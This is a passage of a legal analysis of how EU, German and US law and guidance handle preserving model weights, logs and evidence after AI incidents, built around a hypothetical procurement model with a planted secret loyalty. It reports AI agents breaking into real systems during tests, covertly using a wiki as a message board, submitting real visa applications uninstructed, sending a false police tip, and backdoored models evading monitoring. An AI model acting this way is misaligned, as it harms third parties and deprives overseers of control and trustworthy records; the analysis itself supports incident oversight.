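The law gives claimants even less help in countries without broad pre-trial disclosure. In Germany, each side in a civil case relies mainly on its own evidence. A court can order a party to produce particular documents, but there is no general exchange of files and no close equivalent of the American litigation hold. However, if a party destroys a document to keep it from an opponent, section 444 of the code of civil procedure allows the court to accept the opponent's account of its contents. German judges have also developed a wider doctrine that can count even careless destruction against the party responsible, and in this respect German law is tougher than Rule 37(e).

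Before a lawsuit begins, German courts can also appoint an expert to examine evidence that might otherwise be lost. Having an expert examine the procurement model could be more useful than any later penalty, but only if a bidder found out about the favouritism and went to court before Friday.

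## What the EU AI Act says about evidence after an incident

Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act comes close to a preservation duty because it limits how a company may alter an AI system when investigating a serious incident. Unlike spoliation law, which depends on somebody having a claim, this rule applies whether or not anyone ever sues.

### What Article 73(6) forbids

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. *Article 73* (European Commission) requires a provider that has reported a serious incident to investigate without delay. The investigation must include "a risk assessment of the incident, and corrective action". The provider must also cooperate with the authorities, and must inform them before performing any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the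 causes".

The words "may affect" in Article 73(6) set a low threshold, so a provider can't excuse itself by saying that the change probably made no difference. But the article only requires the provider to give notice before altering the system. It doesn't create a duty to keep the original, since it neither requires a copy nor sets a period for keeping one.

The Act's text supports counting ordinary repair as part of an investigation, because the investigation must include corrective action, and a repair is corrective action. This reading is more sensible than one based on the everyday meaning of "investigation", which would restrain a careful investigator who experiments on the live system but not a product team that overwrites the model to get a clean version live quickly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) goes further and treats any change that could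 harm the assessment as an alteration that needs notice. Its examples include software updates, overwritten training datasets and modified log files, which cover much of the evidence an investigator of a compromised model would want to keep. However, the Commission issued this text as a draft for comment, and even final guidance would not bind a court.

Article 73(6) is less clear about the period before the report. It begins "Following the reporting of a serious incident", and the law firm Latham & Watkins describes the rule as a prohibition on altering the system during the investigation. A provider that repaired its model on day 4 and reported the incident on day 15 could argue that the prohibition had not started when it made the repair. An authority would answer that the text covers "any investigation" and that a provider should not gain by reporting late. The authority's argument seems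 better, but a provider in a hurry might risk making the repair before it reports.

After giving notice, the provider doesn't have to wait or get anyone's consent. It could email the authority at 9:00 to say that it is about to overwrite the weights, and do so at 9:05. The provider would still have to cooperate, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the incident report, but the provision requiring those measures was written mainly to get dangerous products off the market. An authority that read the email at once might demand a copy of the weights. Otherwise it would have a useful record that an earlier version had existed and of when the provider destroyed it, but not the weights themselves.

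A cautious provider can avoid most of these questions by copying the complete system and repairing the copy. The repair then arguably can't affect a later evaluation, because the original is still available. Article 73(6) therefore gives providers a mild incentive to keep the original, but doesn't require it.

### Who has to report, and how soon

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market, including providers based elsewhere. The legal category "high-risk" covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the National Law Review, these uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

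Organisations that use a system in their work, which the Act calls deployers, must tell both the provider and the authorities about any serious incident they identify. The European Commission's draft gives them 24 hours. If they can't reach the provider, the provider's obligations pass to them. A cloud host that only runs somebody else's system would normally be neither a provider nor a deployer, so Article 73(6) would not stop it from deleting its own copy. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where a secret loyalty could do a lot of damage.

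According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
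- serious harm to property or the environment

The draft guidance interprets some of these narrowly. A breach of rights counts only if it significantly interferes with them on a large scale, as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people across several EU countries. A provider that doesn't yet know enough can send an incomplete report first.

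### What applies in December 2026

Article 73 has little practical effect at the moment because in July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law that postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the law as Regulation 2026/1744. A timetable from FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

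Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026 because the amending law did not postpone it. The amended text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* defers three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But one of the deferred sections contains the test for whether a system is high-risk, so Article 73 is formally in force for a category of systems that does not yet exist in law. A provider that overwrote a suspect hiring model this month would therefore almost certainly not breach Article 73.

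### Models with systemic risk

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters on every token would cross the threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens, which is a small training set by current standards. The procurement model would therefore probably qualify, provided it is general-purpose and not built only to rank bids.

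These rules are already in force. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Article 55 has no equivalent of Article 73(6), so a provider can alter the model without first informing anyone. The power to demand access is also of little use for a version the provider has already overwritten.

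The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives more detail. It is a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its reporting deadlines match those in Article 73 for deaths, disrupted infrastructure and most other harm. It adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including unauthorised access to weights or "associated assets" in secure storage. Providers who sign the code must report when they suspect with reasonable likelihood that their model was involved.

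The code's retention rules cover documents. Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep documentation of the relevant information they gather about an incident for at least five years. Measure 10.1 requires them to keep descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. Neither measure mentions weights, checkpoints or training data, so a signatory could delete a model within days as long as it kept the required documents. A lawyer might argue that a saved checkpoint is itself documentation of relevant information, but that reading stretches the wording considerably.

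The reporting sequence also does little to protect the weights. The first report must identify the model and the chain of events, but the signatory can provide the root-cause analysis later. It must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the code, an incident is resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the risk. A developer could therefore finish the repair, overwrite the weights and still have nearly two months to explain what had been wrong with them. A sensible developer would keep the weights to write a good analysis, but the code does not require this.

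### Does reporting depend on luck?

OpenAI reported the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Herbosch (2026) argues in the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that Europe may simply have been lucky, even though this looks like a success for the Act.

The argument is partly about the definition of a serious incident, which legislators wrote for AI systems and later relied on for general-purpose models without adapting it. The only listed harm that plausibly fits the intrusion is serious harm to property, and the Act seems to mean physical property, which the agents did not damage. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models also count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they don't bind companies or courts.

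The Act's duties mainly apply to models on the EU market, but the model chiefly responsible for the intrusion was an internal prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident under the Act, including the prototype's role. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for staying silent.

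Küsters, a digitalisation expert at the think tank cep, concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act probably did not cover even this incident, because Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market.

OpenAI's other incidents give the criticism some support. In May 2026, its agents targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident but had not received a formal report. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board. Euractiv wrote that it had not, but according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German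 wiki*, the Commission confirmed a report and declined to give its date.

The best reply is that courts should interpret the Act by its purpose, and LawAI itself offers much of this argument. The reporting duty exists so that the AI Office learns about systemic risks from companies that know far more than it does. EU courts routinely consider a law's aims and context as well as its wording. The definition of a serious incident also includes indirect causes, so a provider can't avoid reporting just because another model caused most of the damage. Only the Commission enforces these rules, and it has already published a broad interpretation of them.

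The Commission has also sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises later questions about how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. A company that interprets its duty narrowly therefore risks difficult questions later and possibly a fine.

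This answer works fairly well when at least one of the models involved is on the market. It is weaker for purely internal models, which LawAI itself doubts the Act covers. It also does little to preserve evidence. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems incident in September, about four months after it happened, and routine deletion could have removed the access logs by then. OpenAI kept the prototype from the Hugging Face intrusion, but Article 55 did not require it to.

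LawAI's recommendations for the EU cover only reporting. Its separate proposals for California would require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

### A hidden preference that has injured nobody

Article 73 would not protect the procurement model, even after the high-risk rules take effect, because Annex III does not list procurement. If the same developer sold a hiring system that secretly favoured graduates of one university, Article 73 could apply, but only once the favouritism had led to one of the listed harms. The draft guidance counts "unexpected system behaviour" as an incident or malfunction, but without such a harm it is not a serious incident.

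Article 55 and the code are more relevant, assuming that the procurement model has systemic risk and the developer has signed the code. The answer then depends on what the developer finds:

| Finding | Would the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| The model favours one company, but no bid has been affected | No |
| Other bidders have lost contracts | Probably not, since lost income is not damage to property |
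| The model marks down bidders because of their owners' ethnicity | Probably, within 15 days, if it happens on a large scale |
| An intruder swapped the weights at a host, but no bid has been affected | Probably, within five days, as a cybersecurity breach |
| The engineer added the 300 examples from an account with valid access | Unclear, because the code refers to an "unauthorised actor" |

A hidden preference that has injured nobody is therefore not a serious incident in itself. The code defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories have to report near misses only as part of a pattern connected to an actual serious incident.

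The developer may not know at first whether anyone has been harmed, and it may need the old weights and logs to find out. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise similar US state laws for making the duty to report depend on facts that the report is supposed to reveal. This criticism applies even more strongly to the EU AI Act, because repairing the model can destroy the evidence of those facts.

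Even the five-day deadline would come too late to protect the weights. If the developer suspected on Monday that an intruder had swapped them, its first report would not be due until Saturday, and the product team wants the new model live on Friday.

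## What US incident-reporting laws and federal guidance ask for

In the United States, state laws impose the binding duties to report AI incidents, while the federal government has mostly relied on voluntary guidance and its prosecutors. Neither California nor New York requires a developer to keep a suspect model's weights after an incident. Federal guidance does ask companies to preserve evidence, but it largely leaves out deliberately compromised models.

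### Who must report, and how soon

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required developers of the largest models to report certain incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the final version on 27 March 2026.

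The final version is much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90% and copied California's definition of a large developer, which depends on revenue. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, finds that the two laws define a reportable incident identically. They differ mainly on deadlines and penalties:

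| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has some connection with New York; academic research is exempt |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if somebody is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
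| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Duty to keep weights or logs after an incident | None | None |

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the EU AI Act's. By the same rule of thumb, a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters on every token would cross it after about 17 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a large model today. But many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. If the procurement model used a twentieth of them, it would need more than 330 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so it would almost certainly fall outside both laws.

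Size also affects enforcement. A developer counts as large if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year. If the procurement developer takes in $1 million a day, its revenue is $365 million a year, so in California it would have to report an incident, but the attorney general couldn't fine it for failing to do so. The two cloud hosts would have no duty to report, because both laws apply to whoever trained the model.

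These laws may also be temporary. State laws like these conflict with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

### Tampering that has hurt nobody

A developer in either state has to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
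- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The laws define such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done something specific, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack by itself.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
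- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first item covers tampering with weights only if somebody is physically hurt. If an intruder altered a model that hospitals use to check drug doses, and the developer discovered the change before any patient received a wrong dose, the developer would have nothing to report under this item. Europe's voluntary code of practice is stricter. It gives signatories five days to report a serious breach involving access to weights, whether or not anyone is injured.

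The procurement developer wouldn't have to report under the first item even if it proved that the engineer had planted the favouritism, because the losing bidders lost money but suffered no bodily injury.

The fourth item is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, so it is the most likely to cover a secret loyalty. A model that conceals its allegiance from its developer's monitoring is arguably deceiving the developer. But the developer would also have to connect the deception to a catastrophic risk, which is hard for a model that ranks bids. SB 53 also excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out, which is where auditors are most likely to find a loyalty. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained mostly just failed to reveal their loyalty when asked, and a court might not consider that a deceptive technique.

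New York's legislature originally chose a broader rule. Under the bill it passed in June 2025, unauthorised access to a model's weights counted as a safety incident if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. That rule would not have covered the procurement case, because the harm was commercial, but it would have covered an intruder who planted a backdoor in a model capable of serious cyberattacks.

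SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. In its findings, the California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it may then need to pass more laws. A developer can therefore report a compromised model that the law does not cover, although it may be reluctant to volunteer bad news about itself.

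### Why a report is no substitute for the evidence

A report tells an authority what the developer believes happened, and preserved evidence lets somebody else check whether the developer is right.

The reports can be very short. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, New York's reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California asks for the same four things. If the procurement case were reportable, the developer could write, "On Monday we found that our model ranked one company's bids too high. We traced this to an imbalance in the training data and have retrained the model."

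The developer might sincerely believe this explanation and still be wrong about the cause. To check it, an official would need Monday's weights, the fine-tuning data and the access log. If the product team had overwritten the weights and the log had expired, the official would have only the developer's account, possibly from the same executive who had planted the favouritism.

A developer that preserves evidence but doesn't report the incident could keep that evidence intact for years without any outsider knowing to ask for it.

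California's 15-day reporting deadline would come too late to preserve the weights. A developer that discovered an incident on Monday could repair the model on Friday by overwriting its weights, then report 11 days later. New York's 72-hour deadline would fall on Thursday, so an official could ask the developer to delay the repair. But the official might have to rely mostly on persuasion. New York's attorney general can seek an injunction against a violation of the RAISE Act, but overwriting the weights would not in itself be a violation.

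Neither deadline starts until somebody notices the incident, which can take months. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 while Anthropic was testing it. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. In such a case, a company that deleted its logs after 30 days could meet any reporting deadline but have very little to report.

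SB 53 could create a preservation duty indirectly. Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. If a developer promised in its framework to copy suspect weights before repairing them, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking that promise. But the law doesn't require the promise, and a developer could later remove it, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The law sets a five-year retention period only for the unredacted versions of documents that a developer publishes with redactions.

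### The federal practices on evidence

US federal documents now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, under an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The new name doesn't imply a more capable system.

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The fifth practice is "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence", and the sixth is "Mitigate and Shut Down Undesired Activity". Putting evidence collection before shutdown is sensible for organisations worried about losing evidence, but the agencies want all ten practices consulted throughout an incident rather than followed in strict sequence.

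According to Hoefer, the practices call for organisations to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, and investigate the root cause. They also call for organisations to write a report afterwards and strengthen their controls before restarting the agents. A developer that did all this would have most of what an investigator needs to find out who did what and when, and would be in a much better position than one that had only filed a brief report with the state of California.

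Some of the advice on prevention could make evidence easier to lose. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that are deleted after one task. This improves security because an agent can't leave a program or a note behind for its next run, but it also erases anything stored only on the machine, including the logs and the agent's working files. A developer that follows this advice should therefore send its logs to separate storage while the agent is running.

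The agencies also recommend restricting how anyone can copy model weights, which protects against theft and against agents that try to copy themselves. These restrictions would also apply to an emergency copy for investigators, so the developer would need to decide in advance who may authorise one. Otherwise, the procurement developer's security staff could find on Monday evening that only the engineer's manager has permission.

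Federal guidance on evidence is still developing. NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas that need further work.

### Why a backdoored model falls outside the definition

The ten practices are for "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. In Hoefer's example, from Anthropic's tests, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and, without being told to, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026.

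The agencies' definition of a control incident doesn't fit a compromised model well. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to act. In a footnote, the agencies explain that the actions of an "intentionally backdoored model" count as instructed, so they don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. For example, if an intruder trains an agent to send files abroad whenever it sees a certain phrase, under this definition the agent is following the intruder's instructions when it sends them.

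This distinction is reasonable for the guidance's purpose. When an agent exceeds its instructions on its own, the developer needs to understand the agent and improve its containment. If somebody planted the behaviour, the developer also needs to find that person and work out how they got in. Under the "primary cause" wording, a backdoored agent could still cause a control incident if it did something the intruder never intended.

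A developer usually can't tell the two apart at first. Cohere, for example, couldn't establish whether anybody had intended the Alibaba model's attempted upload. If a developer had to classify such an event before deciding how to respond, it would need the evidence to find out whether the guidance on keeping evidence applied.

The agencies also mention cybersecurity incidents, a category that suits tampering better. NIST's existing definition of these covers anything that jeopardises the integrity of information or an information system without lawful authority, as well as violations of security policies. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem. When someone alters a model's weights, the model is instead the target, as systems and information are in a cybersecurity incident.

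For the procurement model, the classification depends on which explanation turns out to be true:

| Explanation for the favouritism | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bias in the training data | Doubtful, because the model only gives advice and may not count as an agent | No |
| An outsider filled public web pages with praise for the company | Probably not, because an adversary caused the behaviour | Arguable, because the outsider never entered the developer's systems |
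| The engineer added the 300 examples without review | No | Probably, as a violation of security policy |
| Somebody swapped the weights at a host | No | Yes |

Unlike the state laws, the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident doesn't require an injury. It also covers an engineer with valid access more clearly than Europe's code of practice, which may not cover such an employee. But the federal guidance has no instructions specific to AI, so a security team following it might copy the hard drives and network logs but overlook the model's earlier checkpoints. NIST has planned separate work on responding to attacks on AI systems, where advice on keeping checkpoints would fit.

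In its announcement of the practices, the NSA (2026) also describes control incidents more loosely than the document it helped to write. It says they occur when agents take significant actions with real-world effects "that are outside of the user’s intent". A backdoored agent's actions would usually meet that description. The footnote is more precise and should prevail, but a developer that had read only the announcement might apply the practices to a backdoor, and would probably be better prepared as a result.

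### What prosecutors will look for

On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a nine-page memorandum on how to judge a company's controls over AI. It applies to companies that "develop, deploy, or use" AI (Department of Justice, 2026), and its definition of AI is broad enough to include many ordinary business tools. The memorandum would cover the procurement developer, both hosts and the purchasing departments, however much computing power went into the model.

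*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes the Justice Department's guidance on records. Prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions, decisions, warnings and actions of the people involved, and of what the system did. They should also ask whether people independent of the events could reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. They may question choices such as zero data retention, under which a provider doesn't store prompts and outputs.

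The memorandum creates no new legal obligation and doesn't require any particular method of keeping records. It matters because prosecutors have discretion over whether to charge a company and on what terms, and they consider the quality of its compliance programme when deciding. They may treat a company more harshly if it can't explain what its model did. Good records also give the company a better chance of persuading them that one employee acted alone.

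Poor records don't make a company guilty, though. According to Robinson, the memorandum tells prosecutors that weak controls alone don't establish criminal intent under most statutes, and that a system's unexpected behaviour alone doesn't create criminal liability. Prosecutors can also give a company credit for a sound programme that failed to prevent a crime.

Suppose a federal agency used the procurement model to choose suppliers, and the favoured company had paid the engineer. Prosecutors would want to know what the engineer did, who received the audit's warning on Monday, what the product team decided, and how the model ranked the bids. They could learn all of this from messages, access logs and conversation logs, so the developer could argue that it had provided a reliable account even if it had overwritten the weights.

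The weights would matter if the engineer said that the model had always favoured the company. Nobody could test that defence without Monday's weights and the checkpoint from before the 300 examples, and a prosecutor could reasonably say that the account was unreliable on the most important point. The memorandum allows this reading but doesn't require it. Prosecutors have had only two days to apply the memorandum, and the department has said that it may revise the text.

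The question about people independent of the events is especially useful when an executive is a suspect. If only the executive's own team could retrieve the logs, the developer would not have a good answer.

### Pressure to fix the model quickly

Federal officials have also been telling companies to repair faulty AI systems quickly, for example in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document from September 2026. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that companies should have rigorous internal controls to make sure their technology works as planned, and should detect problems quickly and fix them. A developer could follow that advice by copying the weights before repairing the model, or by overwriting the weights immediately without keeping a copy.

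Hoefer reports that in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report such incidents and fix any damage immediately. The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for reporting incidents to the federal government. Hoefer describes the process as covering breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, so unlike the ten practices, it could include tampering. Its effect on evidence retention will depend largely on whether it asks developers to keep the affected model as well as report the incident.

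The Justice Department also rewards speed. In a passage Smalley quotes, it tells prosecutors that detection that allows "timely remediation and self-reporting" can strongly support a finding that a compliance programme was working. The procurement developer's lawyers could cite that passage in favour of meeting the Friday deadline. They should cite the question about preserving evidence in the same meeting, but it applies once an investigation begins, and investigators may not have heard of the model by Friday.

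## Audit-trail rules and the privacy limits on logs

An audit trail consists of records that a company makes routinely, before anyone suspects anything, so that somebody can later reconstruct what happened. A preservation duty begins at a particular moment and requires the company to keep whatever records it has then. The procurement developer can freeze its logs on Tuesday, but this will save the record of who added the 300 examples only if its systems made one and nobody has deleted it.

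How much a later freeze can save depends largely on the rules for routine logging. These rules also conflict with privacy law, because some of the most useful logs contain other people's conversations.

### Old transcripts that nobody had checked

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In the runs that went wrong, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Within a day, staff found three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April.

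By the end of July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The incidents came to light because Anthropic generally stores the transcripts of such tests. If it had deleted them each month, an order on 23 July to preserve everything would have saved very little evidence from April.

The first search was also incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, those of the January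 incident would have been gone by August.

The stored transcripts also let Anthropic correct its own explanation of the attacks. An investigator of a compromise would want to do the same, though these incidents were not compromises because nobody planted the behaviour in the models. In July the company said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was a simulation, as they had written in their reasoning. Its researchers later restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, after editing the evidence they would see. Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, behaved much the same when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards carrying on, and that the company should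 not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed.

That experiment requires both the transcripts and the weights. The January incident involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, so repeating the experiment for that incident would require the same checkpoint. The version customers later used would be a poor substitute.

Stored logs are not much use until somebody reads them. In a September letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress complained that the April incident had gone undetected for about three months and that the company had not given them information they had requested. The law firm Lowenstein calls retention "a precondition, not control." It adds that the party that caused the harm may hold the records and may not review them until something outside the company prompts it to. In the April incident, the prompt was a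 competitor's admission. In the procurement case, the culprit might be among the people deciding whether to review the logs.

Logging can also stop without anybody noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's filters from blocking requests by about 50,000 contractors. It also stopped the system from recording what the filters flagged. Anthropic could still check what the contractors had done because it had the raw transcripts. This is a good argument for keeping two records that don't depend on the same setting, especially where an insider might change it.

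### What the EU AI Act requires companies to log

The AI Act has separate rules on logs and documents for high-risk systems. Article 12, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the systems in use.

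The Act lists what to record for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who checked the results. For other uses, the provider must decide what is appropriate to record. If a hiring system secretly favoured one university's graduates, its provider might have logged the time and result of each assessment but not the full text, and could argue that this was enough.

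Three other articles say who keeps what:

- **Article 18.** The provider keeps its technical documentation, quality-management records and certificates for ten years after the system reaches the market.
- **Article 19.** The provider keeps the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Article 26(6).** The deployer, for example an employer using the hiring system, also keeps the logs under its control for at least six months.

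Authorities can access the provider's logs by making a reasoned request. Nobody has to keep the weights, checkpoints or training data. Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and does not mention making a copy first.

The logging duties are still useful, because a record of modifications could show that somebody had swapped the weights. But the duties apply to the system in operation, so they may not cover who edited the fine-tuning data months earlier. Six months is also a short time to keep logs when a problem is hidden. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the company discovers the break-in after nine months.

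None of these duties applies before December 2027, and many existing systems will remain exempt after that. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the July 2026 amending law, a system already on the market when the rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

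Article 75a, added by the same amending law, is much closer to a preservation duty. It lets the AI Office order a company to retain "all data and documents" that the office considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act, and fine a company that disobeys. Such an order could easily include model weights. The power covers AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, with some exceptions, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

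The AI Office can issue such an order only if it knows about a problem and the order relates to an obligation under the Act. The procurement developer may well come under the AI Office because it built both the model and the product. But a procurement system isn't high-risk, so there are few obligations for the office to check. An order could be far more useful for the hiring system once the high-risk rules apply.

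### Records and audits in US law

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much broader California record-keeping bill, Senate Bill 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to keep their safety plans, audit reports and test records for as long as a model was available, plus five years. The test records would have needed enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to record when their biggest customers connected and from which internet addresses. In a passage quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted regulation based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

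Even SB 1047 did not require developers to keep old weights. An outsider could have read exactly how a developer tested a model, but could not have repeated the test without that version's weights.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep details of their tests for as long as they deployed a model, plus five years. The final version largely follows California's SB 53, which has no such clause, so developers probably won't have to keep these records when the law takes effect in January.

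Legislators have since put more effort into audits. An early version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't require them. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires an independent audit every year. LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the Illinois law, like California's and New York's, doesn't specify what investigation should follow an incident or what evidence to keep.

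Newsom signed two more California bills on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 governs how outside organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) describes the standards as the first of their kind in the country. The bills don't appear to require any developer to hire an auditor.

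The record-keeping provisions in the bills cover the auditor's records. A June version of SB 813 made an auditor's "failure to maintain adequate documentation" a factor in suspending its registration, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). An auditor's file might show that the procurement model favoured one company on Monday, which would be valuable if the developer later denied it, but the file wouldn't normally include the model itself. The committee's analysis also quotes a policy proposal from Anthropic under which independent evaluators would promise not to copy or retain confidential information. That makes sense as protection against theft, but it would prevent an evaluator from keeping a spare copy of the evidence.

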